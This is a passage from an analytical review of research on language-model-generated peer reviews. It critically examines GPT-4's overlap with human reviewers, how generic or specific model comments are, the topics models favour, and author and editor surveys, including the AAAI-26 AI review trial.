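Liang and colleagues suggest that rejected papers have more obvious flaws, which both humans and GPT-4 can find. This is plausible, but agreement among human reviewers may also lead to rejection, because an area chair has a stronger reason to reject a paper when several reviewers report the same serious fault than when each has a different minor complaint. GPT-4 had no influence on the decisions, and its overlap also rose sharply for rejected papers, which supports the idea that their flaws were easy to see. Reviewers may also write more criticisms of papers they want to reject, which would raise the overlap even if the flaws were no more obvious.

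GPT-4's lead over the human baseline is about twice as large for the best papers as for the rejected ones. Perhaps reviewers who find little wrong with an excellent paper turn to their own interests, while GPT-4 sticks to points that at least one reviewer usually makes. A reviewer can beat the baseline just by making common criticisms. Suppose three people review a paper, and each asks for more comparisons with other methods and adds three criticisms that nobody else makes. Any two of them share one of their four comments, so their hit rate is 25%. A model that only asked for more comparisons would score 100%.

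### Which human comments GPT-4 repeated

Coverage, the share of human comments that GPT-4 also makes, is much lower than these hit rates and would matter more to an author thinking of replacing a reviewer with GPT-4. Liang and colleagues found that GPT-4 raised 11.39% of the comments made by only one Nature-family reviewer, 20.67% of those made by two, and 31.67% of those made by three or more.

Papers had an average of 2.8 reviewers, so a comment made by three or more reviewers usually came from all of them. GPT-4 missed more than two-thirds of these comments. It also missed nearly nine in ten of the comments made by only one reviewer, which account for most human comments.

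Liang and colleagues interpret the upward trend as a sign that GPT-4 can identify what people generally consider major issues. As further support, they note that GPT-4 was more likely to raise points that came near the beginning of a human review. There are several reasons to doubt this conclusion.

The trend may result from how comments are counted. A criticism that two reviewers made appears in the data twice, in different words, so GPT-4 has two chances to match it. Suppose each version is as likely to be matched as a comment from a single reviewer (11.39% for the Nature family), and one match is enough. The chance of at least one match is then 1 − (1 − 0.1139)² = 21.5% for two reviewers and 1 − (1 − 0.1139)³ = 30.4% for three. The next table compares these predictions with the reported coverage.

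| Reviewers who made the comment | Nature family, reported | Nature family, predicted | ICLR, reported | ICLR, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 11.39% | – | 15.39% | – |
| Two | 20.67% | 21.5% | 26.21% | 28.4% |
| Three or more | 31.67% | 30.4% | 39.33% | 39.4% |

The predictions are very close, although they assume that GPT-4 is no more likely to make a comment because several reviewers share it. They also assume that the chances of a match are independent, which exaggerates the effect, because two versions of one criticism tend to match or fail together. And they apply only if a shared comment counted as matched when any one reviewer's version matched. Liang and colleagues describe the measure as the "likelihood that a human reviewer comment matches a GPT-4 comment", which could also mean that they scored each reviewer's version separately. In that case extra chances to match could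 not explain the trend, and GPT-4 would be more likely to make the comments that reviewers share.

Even if GPT-4 does favor comments that several reviewers share, that would not show that it finds the major issues. Several reviewers may make the same comment because it is important or because it is easy to think of. Asking for more experiments or clearer writing takes less expertise than spotting a mistake in a proof. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, one committee sometimes found an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method that the other committee missed. Liang's measure would count a fault that only one reviewer noticed among the less important comments.

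The order of the comments is somewhat better evidence, since many reviewers begin with their main concerns. But reviewers also tend to begin with general remarks and end with details such as unclear labels and missing references. GPT-4 read an incomplete text without figures, so it would have struggled to raise the same details whether or not it had a good sense of what mattered.

A more direct test would plant known errors in papers and see whether GPT-4 finds them, which Liang and colleagues proposed as future work. *MARG* describes a similar but informal test, done while its instructions for GPT-4 were being developed. Some papers had a whole section deleted, and others had absurd claims added, such as that the proposed method "achieves artificial general intelligence". The system often had trouble recognising these errors. *MARG* reports no success rate, and its system was not Liang's,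 but these failures are hard to reconcile with a general ability to find major faults.

*AI-assisted peer review*, a narrative review of what such tools mean for reviewers and authors, quotes the Nature-family and ICLR hit rates and warns that this kind of overlap does not establish equal methodological judgement. The coverage figures support this warning, but they have no human baseline. An additional human reviewer might also have missed many of the points that several reviewers made, so the figures can't show that GPT-4 is worse than a human at finding them.

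### Hand matching, preprints and other models

Liang and colleagues ran several checks on the main result. In the most important one, four people matched comments on 400 Nature-portfolio papers by hand. The hit rate was 28% between GPT-4 and a human reviewer and 25% between two human reviewers. Liang and colleagues call these figures similar in the journal article, while Liang calls the first higher than the second in the dissertation. Neither text gives a margin of error for the two percentages, so "similar" is the safer description.

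Because published papers have already been revised, the team also had GPT-4 review the preprints it found on Research Square for 408 of the Nature-family papers. Of GPT-4's comments on these preprints, 55.4% matched a comment from at least one human reviewer, compared with 57.55% for the published versions in the full sample. The preprints should have produced a higher figure if revision had removed many of the faults that GPT-4 would otherwise have reported.

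Using published versions did not distort the result much, which is reassuring but slightly odd, because authors usually revise a paper to address reviewers' comments. One possible explanation is that many of the shared comments were about things that a revision rarely changes, such as the study's scope or how far its results apply. GPT-4 could make those comments equally well before and after the revision. The 408 papers may also differ from the rest of the sample in ways that hide an effect.

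The researchers also compared the March and June 2023 releases of GPT-4 and found their feedback very consistent. Two open models, Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) and Falcon (40 billion), did significantly worse than GPT-4. Fluent, review-like text was therefore not enough to reach the human–human baseline, and the measure can distinguish a stronger model from a weaker one. To address the concern that generic remarks produced the overlap, the researchers ran a shuffling test that paired GPT-4's reviews with human reviews of other papers.

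### A rerun with a stricter matcher

All of Liang's own checks use the same basic definition of a match. *MARG* includes a small rerun with a stricter definition. Its developers used Liang's instructions to generate reviews of 30 papers from ARIES, a collection of papers with their human reviews, and also used GPT-4 to match comments.

Their matcher worked in two stages. GPT-4 first compared the complete lists of comments five times, with the order shuffled each time, and kept any pair it matched at least twice. It then assessed each of these pairs separately. A pair counted only if the two comments were at least moderately related and the generated comment was at least as specific as the human one. In one of their examples, a reviewer complains that a paper lacks comparisons and names two that the authors could add, while the generated comment is only a general request for a comparison with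 existing methods. GPT-4 rated the two comments as highly related, but they did not count as a match because the generated one was less specific.

| | Comments per review | Hit rate | Coverage | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang's procedure | 4.0 | 9.96% | 9.67% | 5.58% |
| Human reviewer | 4.7 | 12.00% | 9.42% | 5.45% |
| *MARG*'s full system | 19.8 | 4.41% | 15.84% | 3.53% |

GPT-4's hit rate is about a quarter of the 39.23% that Liang and colleagues found at ICLR. *MARG* attributes the drop mainly to its more conservative matching, though the papers and the software for reading PDFs were also different. The human baseline fell by a similar proportion, and GPT-4 is still slightly behind the human reviewers on hit rate and slightly ahead on coverage. Neither difference means much, because GPT-4 made only about 120 comments on the 30 papers, so a gap of two percentage points corresponds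 to two or three comments.

The comparison between GPT-4 and human reviewers therefore seems much more robust than the percentages. Under a far stricter matcher, GPT-4 still overlapped with a human reviewer about as much as another reviewer did, but the share of its comments that overlapped was no longer about a third.

The last row of the table helps to explain GPT-4's low coverage in Liang's study. *MARG*'s full system also runs on GPT-4, but it divides the paper among several copies of the model and has separate groups look for problems with the experiments, the clarity and the novelty. It wrote nearly five times as many comments as Liang's procedure and covered 15.84% of the human ones instead of 9.67%. GPT-4 could probably have made some of the human comments it missed in Liang's study if it had written a longer list. However, under 5% of the comments on *MARG*'s longer list matched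 those of a given reviewer.

### Venues and missing text

Liang and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on what language models can offer, because they tested one model with one set of instructions and no additional training. That is reasonable for better models and instructions, but the overlap could be lower for other kinds of papers. All of the venues are prestigious and publish in English, and the Nature-family papers had all passed peer review. The researchers hope the tool will help people who have trouble getting feedback, especially on early drafts, but their samples contain few such manuscripts. The rejected ICLR papers are probably the closest, and they had the highest overlap, but they come from a single field.

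The missing text most likely put GPT-4 at a disadvantage, because it couldn't criticise an analysis it hadn't seen. But it could also have created undeserved matches. If the cut removed the methods section, GPT-4 might complain that the paper doesn't describe its methods. A human who had read that section might ask for more detail about the same methods, and the matcher could easily pair the two comments, even though GPT-4's complaint was false. Liang's procedure had no step to catch such mistakes. *MARG* added one to a simpler system that read papers in separate pieces, because that system could report that experiments were missing when they were in another piece. In the added step, the model checked its comments against the rest of the paper.

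## Whether model comments are generic

A model could reach the human–human baseline with remarks that suit almost any paper, such as a request for more experiments. People who call model feedback "generic" sometimes mean this, but they may also mean that a comment names no concrete fault or remedy, or that the model keeps returning to the same few topics. Each complaint needs separate evidence, because a comment can be specific to one paper and still too vague to act on, and a model can make precise comments that all concern the same topic.

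### Comments that would fit any paper

Liang and colleagues tested how much overlap generic remarks would produce by comparing human reviews of each paper with GPT-4's review of a different paper. For Nature-family papers, they chose a random paper from the same journal and broad category, such as physical sciences or health sciences. For ICLR papers, they chose any other paper from the same year. If GPT-4 wrote only generic remarks, its reviews of different papers would match as many human comments as its reviews of the same papers.

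| GPT-4's hit rate | Right paper | Wrong paper |
|---|---|---|
| Nature family, individual reviewer | 30.85% | 0.43% |
| Nature family, at least one reviewer | 57.55% | 1.13% |
| ICLR, individual reviewer | 39.23% | 3.91% |

Very little of GPT-4's measured overlap comes from remarks that reviewers of other papers also make. When its comments are compared with human reviews of a different paper, the overlap rate at the Nature journals is 1.4% of the rate for the correct paper. At ICLR it is 10%, even though the different paper could be on any topic in machine learning. Reviewers in that field probably make standard requests more often, such as testing a method on more datasets, and these can match across papers.

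Neither the preprint nor the main text of the journal article gives a shuffled figure for human reviewers, which would compare one person's review with another person's review of a different paper. Without it, we can't tell whether GPT-4's comments are more generic than a human's. This matters most at ICLR, where GPT-4's hit rate was 3.98 percentage points above the human–human baseline, almost the same as its 3.91% hit rate on the wrong papers. Stock remarks could account for that whole lead if human reviewers would score close to zero on the wrong papers, but they explain none of it if humans would also score about 4%. At the Nature journals, GPT-4's hit rate on the wrong papers was 0.43%, which is too small to explain its lead of 2.27 points whatever the human figure is.

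The shuffling test also misses vague comments that mention the paper's subject. One of GPT-4's comments is a request for more information on the real-world implications of "membership leakage" in language models, a privacy problem in which outsiders can work out whether a model was trained on a particular record. The same request could be made of any paper by changing the subject. But a reviewer of a paper on video prediction wouldn't mention membership leakage, so the comment would match nothing after shuffling. When compared with reviews of its own paper, it might match a much more precise comment about membership leakage.

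Some evidence suggests that the matcher is more likely to pair different comments when they share a subject. In the check against human annotators, GPT-4 wrongly matched 1.75% of the comment pairs that people considered different, and the two comments in each pair came from reviews of the same paper. Assuming about four comments per human review, GPT-4 matched only about 0.1% of the shuffled pairs at the Nature journals and about 1% at ICLR, counting both correct and incorrect matches. Some of the false matches between comments on the same paper probably occur because the comments share a subject but make different points, and shuffling removes those matches.

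The shuffling test also misses generic comments that human reviewers rarely make. If GPT-4 told every author to consider the ethics of their work and no human reviewer ever did, that comment would match nothing before or after shuffling. About 42% of GPT-4's comments on Nature-family papers matched no human reviewer's comment, and the test can't show how many of those are generic.

### Comments that name no fault or remedy

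The supplementary tables in the preprint by Liang and colleagues pair human and GPT-4 comments on the same topic. The examples below are shortened and reworded.

| Topic | Human reviewer | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with earlier work | The comparison is unfair because two of the training objectives have nothing to do with the graph neural network itself. The authors should compare it with other such networks that use the same objectives. | The paper compares its method with only a few others and needs a more comprehensive comparison. |
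| Theoretical soundness | The proof is fairly trivial, because it amounts to saying that a well-trained model gives accurate outputs. | The authors should give more details about how message passing relates to consistency constraints, so that readers can understand the analysis. |
| Novelty | A new combination of existing techniques for video prediction may not be significant enough for ICLR. | The paper should explain more clearly how its method differs from others that use projection features. |
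| Ablation experiments | How much of the improvement comes from the new method, and how much from engineering choices? A simpler problem might help to separate them. | The paper should explain how its auxiliary tasks help, and compare the results with and without them. |
| Ethics | The paper doesn't mention ethics-board approval for its experiment on people. It should also include the instructions to participants. | The paper doesn't discuss its ethical implications, and malicious actors could misuse the research. |

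The human comments on comparisons and theory explain what is wrong and why. The one on comparisons identifies which objectives caused the problem and which experiment would fix it, while GPT-4's request for a "more comprehensive" comparison doesn't specify which methods are missing. GPT-4's comment on theory is a request for a clearer explanation and doesn't address whether the theory is sound. On novelty, the human reviewer doubts that the contribution is large enough, while GPT-4's comment is only a request to describe it better.

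GPT-4's comment on ablation experiments is about as useful as the human's. An ablation experiment removes part of a method to see how much that part contributes, and GPT-4's comment specifies which part to remove. The two comments on reproducibility are both routine requests, the human's for the code and GPT-4's for more details of the experimental setup. Human reviewers often make vague requests, too. In the content analysis of reviews, most comments on method were requests for more information, clarification or justification.

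These pairs show what the difference can look like, but not how common it is. The researchers chose them to illustrate topics, and in several pairs the two comments are clearly about different papers. GPT-4's vagueness is harder to excuse because the model was instructed to be as specific and detailed as possible. Most authors in Liang's survey found its feedback less specific than many human reviews.

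Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026) measured this more systematically in *PRAIB*, a benchmark based on 1,000 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS between 2021 and 2025. They counted how often each review mentions a particular part of the paper, such as a figure, section, equation or theorem. They also used a language model to classify whether each review engages with the paper's mathematics by discussing a specific equation or formal result. This classifier was 96.6% accurate on a human-labelled sample from 30 papers. The five models included OpenReviewer, a small model trained specifically to write reviews.

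| Reviewer | References to parts of the paper | Length in tokens | References per 1,000 tokens | Reviews that engage with the mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2.26 | 532 | 4.2 | 42.7% |
| OpenReviewer | 2.77 | 678 | 4.1 | 40.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.96 | 1,120 | 4.4 | 68.6% |
| GPT-5 | 2.47 | 1,449 | 1.7 | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.84 | 637 | 1.3 | 28.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.74 | 898 | 0.8 | 32.9% |

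GPT-5 makes about as many references per review as human reviewers, which is why Żurawicki and colleagues treat it as close to the human level, but its reviews are 2.7 times as long. The fourth column divides the average number of references by the average length, and on this measure GPT-5 has less than half the human rate. Qwen and OpenReviewer are close to the human rate, so the models differ too much to say that model reviews in general are less specific. These figures come from the more detailed of two sets of instructions, which produced between 1.2 and 5.5 times as many references as the other, depending on the model.

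A comment can refer to a figure and still be generic, as in "Figure 2 could be clearer." Żurawicki's team compared the counts with scores from an automatic scorer trained on human ratings of how useful reviews are, and found correlations of only 0.393 for model reviews and 0.298 for human ones. The results for mathematics are also hard to interpret, because a longer review has more chances to mention an equation. GPT-5 engaged with the mathematics in about 90% of cases where the human reviewer did, but also in 67% to 69% of cases where the human didn't.

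A reviewer can also be specific by naming a missing paper. The four general-purpose models gave no citations in a standard format, while humans averaged 0.11 per review. Of the human citations, 35% could be found in bibliographic databases. The models had no access to outside sources, and the count leaves out informal mentions of other work, so this is weak evidence about the models' ability to name relevant papers.

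*Beyond Human-Likeness* (Yang, Thelwall and He, 2026) examined whether comments give reasons and suggest remedies. The researchers divided 46,748 human reviews of 11,560 ICLR 2025 submissions into single criticisms and questions, and did the same with one review per paper from Google's open model Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters). Gemma then labelled all of them. Gemma's questions were 5.9 percentage points less likely than human ones to point the authors towards a revision. Its criticisms were slightly better supported, averaging 1.75 compared with 1.58 for humans on a five-point scale where 1 is a bare claim and 2 adds evidence. By this measure, most criticisms from either source offer little support.

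Gemma's labels for reasoning were not very reliable. They agreed with a human auditor's on 65.3% of a sample of 150 criticisms, with a kappa of 0.307 (kappa corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect). Labels from a second model, Qwen3-32B, agreed on 88.7%. Most of the main differences between humans and models kept the same direction when Yang's team changed the model that wrote the reviews or the model that labelled them.

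These are shares of the questions in a review, and Gemma's reviews averaged about 10 questions each, compared with 3.3 for a human reviewer's. Despite Gemma's lower share, one of its reviews probably contains more than twice as many questions that point to a revision as one human review. An author would also have to read several times as many other questions to find them.

More demanding instructions did not fix the shortage of suggested revisions. On a sample of 600 papers, Yang and colleagues told Gemma to pay more attention to matters such as the importance of the research, its theoretical contribution and the link between claims and evidence. The argument score rose from 1.77 to 2.96, but the share of questions that pointed to a revision fell from 36.4% to 30.7%, further below the human share of 43.7%.

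Vague comments may also raise a model's measured overlap with human reviewers. *MARG*'s matcher rejected pairs in which the generated comment was less specific than the human one, and GPT-4's hit rate under that rule was only about 10%. Żurawicki and colleagues instead used Gemma 3 12B to decide which human-identified weaknesses a model's review covered, and DeepSeek-V3 covered 70% of them. DeepSeek listed an average of 4.33 weaknesses per review and human reviewers listed 5.58, so nearly every DeepSeek comment would have to match a different human one, unless the matcher let broad comments count for several narrower ones. The latter seems more likely, because DeepSeek rarely refers to anything specific in a paper. The results include no human–human baseline to show how lenient the matcher was.

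### The topics GPT-4 preferred in 2023

Liang and colleagues also compared what the comments were about. They took a random sample of 500 ICLR papers and extracted the comments from the human and GPT-4 reviews. Two researchers with a background in machine learning then labelled each comment with any of 11 topics that applied. Besides the topics in the examples above, the list included clarity, missing citations, the efficiency of the algorithm, the implications of the research, and requests for more datasets. The largest differences were:

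- GPT-4 commented on the implications of the research 7.27 times as often as human reviewers.
- GPT-4 asked for experiments on more datasets 2.19 times as often.
- Human reviewers asked for ablation experiments 6.71 times as often as GPT-4.
- Human reviewers commented on novelty 10.69 times as often.

GPT-4's comments favour two topics that require little understanding of a paper. Nearly all research has implications that could be discussed further, and nearly all machine-learning experiments could include another dataset. Asking for a useful ablation experiment requires knowing how the method's components fit together, and disputing a paper's novelty requires knowing what others have already done. GPT-4's training data ended before either year's conference, so it would often have lacked the closest competing work.

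The gap in novelty comments may also result partly from the study's design. Liang's team instructed GPT-4 to begin each review with a section on significance and novelty. In the team's published example, this section contains only praise, and the extraction step was designed to keep only criticisms. GPT-4 could therefore have discussed novelty in every review without adding to its count. A human reviewer with doubts about novelty would normally list them as a weakness. The figure of 10.69 is better evidence that GPT-4 rarely criticised a lack of novelty than that it ignored the subject.

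The ratios also don't show how common each topic was. Novelty could make up 30% of human comments and 3% of GPT-4's, or 3% and 0.3%, and the first case would matter much more to an author. The ratios don't show that GPT-4 covers a narrower range of topics either, because human reviewers could return to novelty and ablation experiments as predictably as GPT-4 returns to implications and datasets.

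GPT-4 can reach the human–human baseline despite this difference in topics. If it never questioned a paper's novelty, that would lower its coverage of human comments but not its hit rate. An editor who replaced a human reviewer with GPT-4 because their hit rates were similar could lose most of the criticism of novelty without being able to tell from the figures.

### Topics in later models' reviews

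Current models may have different preferences. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 300 submissions to ICLR 2026. The papers were split equally among oral presentations, posters and rejections, matched by subject. Each model wrote one review per paper without web search. The researchers then converted every weakness in the human and model reviews into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and used an algorithm to sort these into 14 groups.

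The models complained more often than human reviewers about missing comparisons with baselines, the existing methods that a new one has to beat, and less often about how much computation a method needs. Limited methodological novelty was one of the three most common themes overall, and Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez list it among the concerns that both humans and models raised frequently. In 2023, by contrast, GPT-4 hardly ever criticised novelty.

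Better models and different instructions are both possible reasons. The 2026 models received ICLR's guidance for reviewers, which includes a question about novel findings under a paper's strong points, followed by a question about whether the paper is weak in any of the same respects. These instructions encourage criticism of novelty, while the 2023 instructions included a section on novelty that GPT-4 could fill with praise. Running the old instructions on a new model would help to separate the two explanations, but nobody appears to have done this.

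The novelty theme also includes insufficient justification of the proposed design, so a model could contribute to it by asking for a justification without doubting that the work was new. GPT-4's example comment on novelty was such a request. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez did not test whether the differences between humans and models on individual themes were statistically significant. Some reviewers may also have used a language model to write their 2026 reviews, which would make the two groups look more alike.

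In *PeerCheck*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the most common keywords in human reviews with those in reviews by GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. The reviews covered 1,920 papers from ICLR 2024 and 2025 and NeurIPS 2024. To reduce the number of machine-written reviews in the human set, they kept only those that a text detector rated at least 80% likely to be human. The most common keyword was "theoretical" for all three models and "methods" for the human reviewers.

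The keywords and the themes give opposite results on baselines and computational demands. "Baseline" is among the top 15 keywords only for human reviewers. "Computational" is on Claude's list and "scalability" is on the lists of GPT-4o and DeepSeek, but neither word is on the human list. This may be because the newer models behave differently. But keywords are a poor guide to criticism, because the counts include praise and miss requests for comparisons with "state-of-the-art methods" that don't use the word "baseline". The themes come only from weaknesses, so they are better evidence of what reviewers criticise.

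The same problem affects novelty. "Novel" is among the top keywords for Claude and DeepSeek, but not for GPT-4o or the human reviewers. Reviews often use the word as a compliment, as in "the paper proposes a novel framework", so a model could use it constantly and never question a paper's novelty. The keyword difference alone therefore doesn't show that the 2023 result has reversed.

Chen and colleagues conclude that models overemphasise theory and undervalue methods and experiments. Their keyword lists only partly support this, since "experimental", "empirical" and "experiments" are all among GPT-4o's top ten. A model can also mention theory often without examining it. DeepSeek-V3 used "theoretical" more than any other keyword in *PeerCheck*, but in *PRAIB* it engaged with a paper's equations or formal results in 28.6% of its reviews, compared with 42.7% of human reviews.

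GPT-4's 2023 habit of asking about the implications of research seems to have lasted, at least in the models that Chen's team tested. GPT-4o's top keywords include "implications" and "real-world", Claude's include "applications", and DeepSeek's include "practical" and "impacts". None of these words is on the human list, though some of the models' uses are probably praise rather than questions.

Yang and colleagues sorted criticisms into two levels. Lower-level criticisms concern facts and procedures, such as a missing detail or a problem with an experiment. Higher-level criticisms concern a paper's assumptions, interpretation, contribution, limitations or importance to the field. Human reviewers made 45.1% of their criticisms at the higher level, compared with 37.9% for Gemma, and the human share was higher for accepted, rejected and withdrawn papers. In the smaller sample, the instructions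 that stressed importance and theoretical contribution raised Gemma's share from 37.7% to 40.6%, which closed less than half of the gap to the human share of 44.6%.

This is consistent with human reviewers paying more attention to novelty but doesn't confirm it, because the higher level combines novelty with several other subjects. A request to discuss the broader importance of a finding would probably count as higher-level too, and GPT-4 made such requests far more often than humans did. Gemma 3 is also much weaker than the models Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez tested.

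None of these later studies repeats the 2023 count of novelty comments, so the tenfold difference may not hold for current models. The best evidence suggests that recent models criticise papers' novelty when prompted to assess it. Those criticisms may be wrong, since Yang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which models still had trouble assessing novelty. All of these comparisons use machine-learning conference papers, where reviewers routinely request baselines, datasets and ablation experiments. A model reviewing a clinical trial or a field study would need to make different standard requests, and may miss different problems.

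## What authors and editors say about model feedback

Overlap studies can show that a model and a human reviewer made the same criticism, but not that the criticism helped anyone. Several teams have therefore asked authors, reviewers and editors what they think of model feedback. Authors know their paper better than any reviewer, so they can quickly spot a misreading. But their answers are harder to interpret than an editor's because they are judging criticism of their own work.

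### The Stanford survey

Liang and colleagues surveyed authors in 2023 as the second half of their study. They recruited researchers through institutional mailing lists and by emailing people who had posted a preprint in computer science or computational biology between January and March of that year. Each participant uploaded one of their own papers, received GPT-4's review by email and completed a six-page questionnaire. This took 15 to 20 minutes and paid $20. The 308 participants came from 110 institutions in the United States.

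The main questions had five possible answers, from 1 (least favourable) to 5 (most favourable). The table gives the percentage of participants who chose each answer.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How helpful was the feedback? | 4.9 | 14.9 | 22.7 | 50.3 | 7.1 |
| How helpful was it compared with human feedback? | 17.5 | 41.9 | 20.1 | 18.8 | 1.6 |
| How specific was it compared with human feedback? | 35.1 | 32.8 | 17.9 | 14.0 | 0.3 |
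| How well did it match the problems you saw or expected? | 6.5 | 22.1 | 37.3 | 27.3 | 6.8 |

In the two comparisons with human feedback, an answer of 1 means much less helpful or specific than most, 2 means less than many but more than some, 3 means about the same, 4 means more than many but less than some, and 5 means much more than most.

The study's best-known survey result is that 57.4% of participants found the feedback helpful. That figure combines the 50.3% who called it helpful with the 7.1% who called it highly helpful. About a fifth called it unhelpful or highly unhelpful.

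Liang and colleagues also report that 82.4% of respondents found GPT-4's feedback more beneficial than feedback from at least some human reviewers. That figure includes everyone who didn't choose the lowest answer, even the 41.9% who found GPT-4 less helpful than many human reviewers. Only 40.5% rated it equal to or better than human feedback, and 20.4% rated it better. If everyone who didn't choose the highest answer is counted instead, 98.3% found GPT-4 less helpful than at least some human reviewers. Both percentages are high because human reviews vary so much in quality that almost any review will be better than some and worse than others.

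GPT-4 did worse on specificity, with 67.9% of participants rating it below many or most human reviewers. In written comments, some complained that its points were vague and not specific to their field, and one said it lacked any in-depth critique of model architecture and design. But 57.4% found the feedback helpful, so many authors evidently think a fairly vague review is worth reading. One participant suggested that it would be especially useful to less experienced authors, who may forget to explain how they built or tested something.

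On the last question in the table, 71.4% of participants saw at least a partial match between the model's feedback and their own view of their paper's problems. Liang and colleagues take this as support for their overlap results, but the question didn't ask about what reviewers had written. A criticism that the author already expected may also add little. One participant said GPT-4 had found limitations that human reviewers didn't mention but the authors already knew about. 65.3% thought the feedback offered, at least to some extent, perspectives that humans had overlooked or underemphasised.

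Half of the participants (50.5%) said they would use the system again, 36.9% said maybe and 12.6% said no. When asked who would benefit from it, 75.7% chose authors, 49.8% reviewers and 34.9% editors or area chairs.

The margin of error on the 57.4% would be about 5.5 percentage points if the participants were a random sample of researchers, but they volunteered. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that people who signed up were probably interested in AI and familiar with it. The payment may have attracted some less enthusiastic people, but it may also have made participants more polite about the system.

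Participants also knew that a machine had written the review. Some may have excused faults that would have annoyed them in a colleague's review, while others may have dismissed good points because of their source. The researchers did not provide a human review of the same paper, so participants had to compare GPT-4's review with their memories of human feedback. An author who has mostly had careless reviewers would rate GPT-4 more highly than one who has had careful ones, even if GPT-4's reviews were equally good. A better design would give each author a human review and a model review of the same paper without saying which was which.

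The survey is reasonable evidence that many researchers who tried GPT-4's feedback found it at least somewhat useful. It is much weaker evidence about how GPT-4 compares with a human reviewer, and it didn't test whether the feedback improved anyone's paper.

### AI reviews at the AAAI-26 conference

A later survey asked about human and model reviews of submissions to AAAI, a large conference run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In its reviewing round of late 2025, every main-track paper that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review and at least two human ones. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that the organisers produced all 22,977 AI reviews in under a day, for less than $1 per paper. OpenAI, a conference sponsor, donated the computing credits.

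The system used OpenAI's GPT-5 and was far more elaborate than Liang's single pass. It examined each paper in five stages, covering story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check results and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The AI reviews gave no score or recommendation and did not replace any human reviewer.

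The organisers attached an optional questionnaire to every review, human or AI. Authors and members of the programme committee rated statements about the review from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They gave 5,834 responses, 2,009 of them about AI reviews. AI reviews scored better on six of the nine criteria that applied to both kinds of review. The table lists the differences in average score that Biswas and colleagues give in their text, with positive numbers where the AI reviews did better.

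| Criterion | AI reviews compared with human reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | +0.61 |
| Useful suggestions on presentation | +0.54 |
| Useful suggestions on research design | +0.49 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoiding technical errors in the review itself | −0.22 |
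| Not overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |

These averages combine responses from authors and committee members in very different proportions. Authors gave 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors rate more harshly than committee members, the human reviews will get lower averages even if neither group prefers AI reviews. For example, if authors rated every review 0 and committee members rated every review 1, the AI reviews would average 0.71 and the human reviews 0.35. That gap is more than half as large as the largest gap in the table. Biswas and colleagues avoided this problem by also calculating the differences separately for each group, and found that they were consistently larger among authors.

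Authors may have preferred the AI reviews partly because those reviews couldn't recommend rejection, and criticism is easier to appreciate without a low score. But authors rated the AI reviews as more thorough whether their papers were accepted or rejected, so resentment over rejection doesn't fully explain that preference.

Few people answered the survey. The 575 author responses about AI reviews cover at most 2.5% of the papers. Biswas and colleagues warn about self-selection, which a large total number of responses doesn't correct for.

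Some questions were only about the AI reviews:

| Statement | Who answered | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI reviews were useful | All | 53.9% | 20.2% |
| AI reviews would be useful in future | All | 61.5% | 14.5% |
| The review found concerns a human would have had difficulty catching | Committee | 46.6% | 21.3% |
| The review overlooked points a human would probably have caught | Committee | 49.4% | 14.0% |
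| The review changed my evaluation or interpretation of the paper | Committee | 13.8% | 55.6% |
| The review raised important points that the human reviews omitted | Authors | 34.4% | 37.6% |

The last row is much less favourable than the 65.3% in the Stanford survey. The Stanford question was easier to agree with, because it asked about new perspectives "at least to some extent" rather than important points. But the AAAI authors had human reviews of the same paper to compare with, so their answers are better evidence of what a model adds. They were almost evenly split, even though GPT-5 is much stronger than the GPT-4 of 2023.

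Committee members were also less enthusiastic than the 53.9% suggests. Many thought the AI reviews caught things that people would miss, but only about one in seven said an AI review had changed their view of a paper. Reviewers may have thought most of the additional points were too minor to affect a decision, or they may already have made up their minds.

GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model, sorted the 320 usable written comments into themes. Respondents most often praised the reviews for turning criticisms into revisions an author could make. The main complaint in the Stanford survey had been a lack of specific and actionable advice. The most common complaint at AAAI was poor judgement of a paper's novelty, significance and impact, followed by excessive attention to minor issues. Respondents also complained about long reviews, factual errors and a shallow understanding of the field.

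Biswas and colleagues also ran a test that supports some of these opinions. They used a language model to plant errors in 120 papers from the previous year's conference, producing 783 altered versions. The review system caught 76.4% of the correctness errors but only 44.8% of the significance errors. No human reviewers took the same test, so the results can't confirm that the system is better than people at finding technical errors.

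### A BMJ editor's ratings

Editors read many reviews and have no paper of their own at stake. In *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, an abstract for the International Congress on Peer Review and Scientific Publication, Alahdab, Franco and colleagues report an experienced editor's preliminary ratings of reviews of five submissions to BMJ, the medical publisher. Each submission had two human reviews and one from each of five models: GPT-4o, o3, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The editor used the Review Quality Instrument, a standard set of eight questions scored from 1 to 5.

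| Aspect of the review | Models | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying strengths and weaknesses | 4.12 | 2.70 |
| Comments on writing, organisation, tables and figures | 3.72 | 1.80 |
| Constructiveness | 4.00 | 3.00 |

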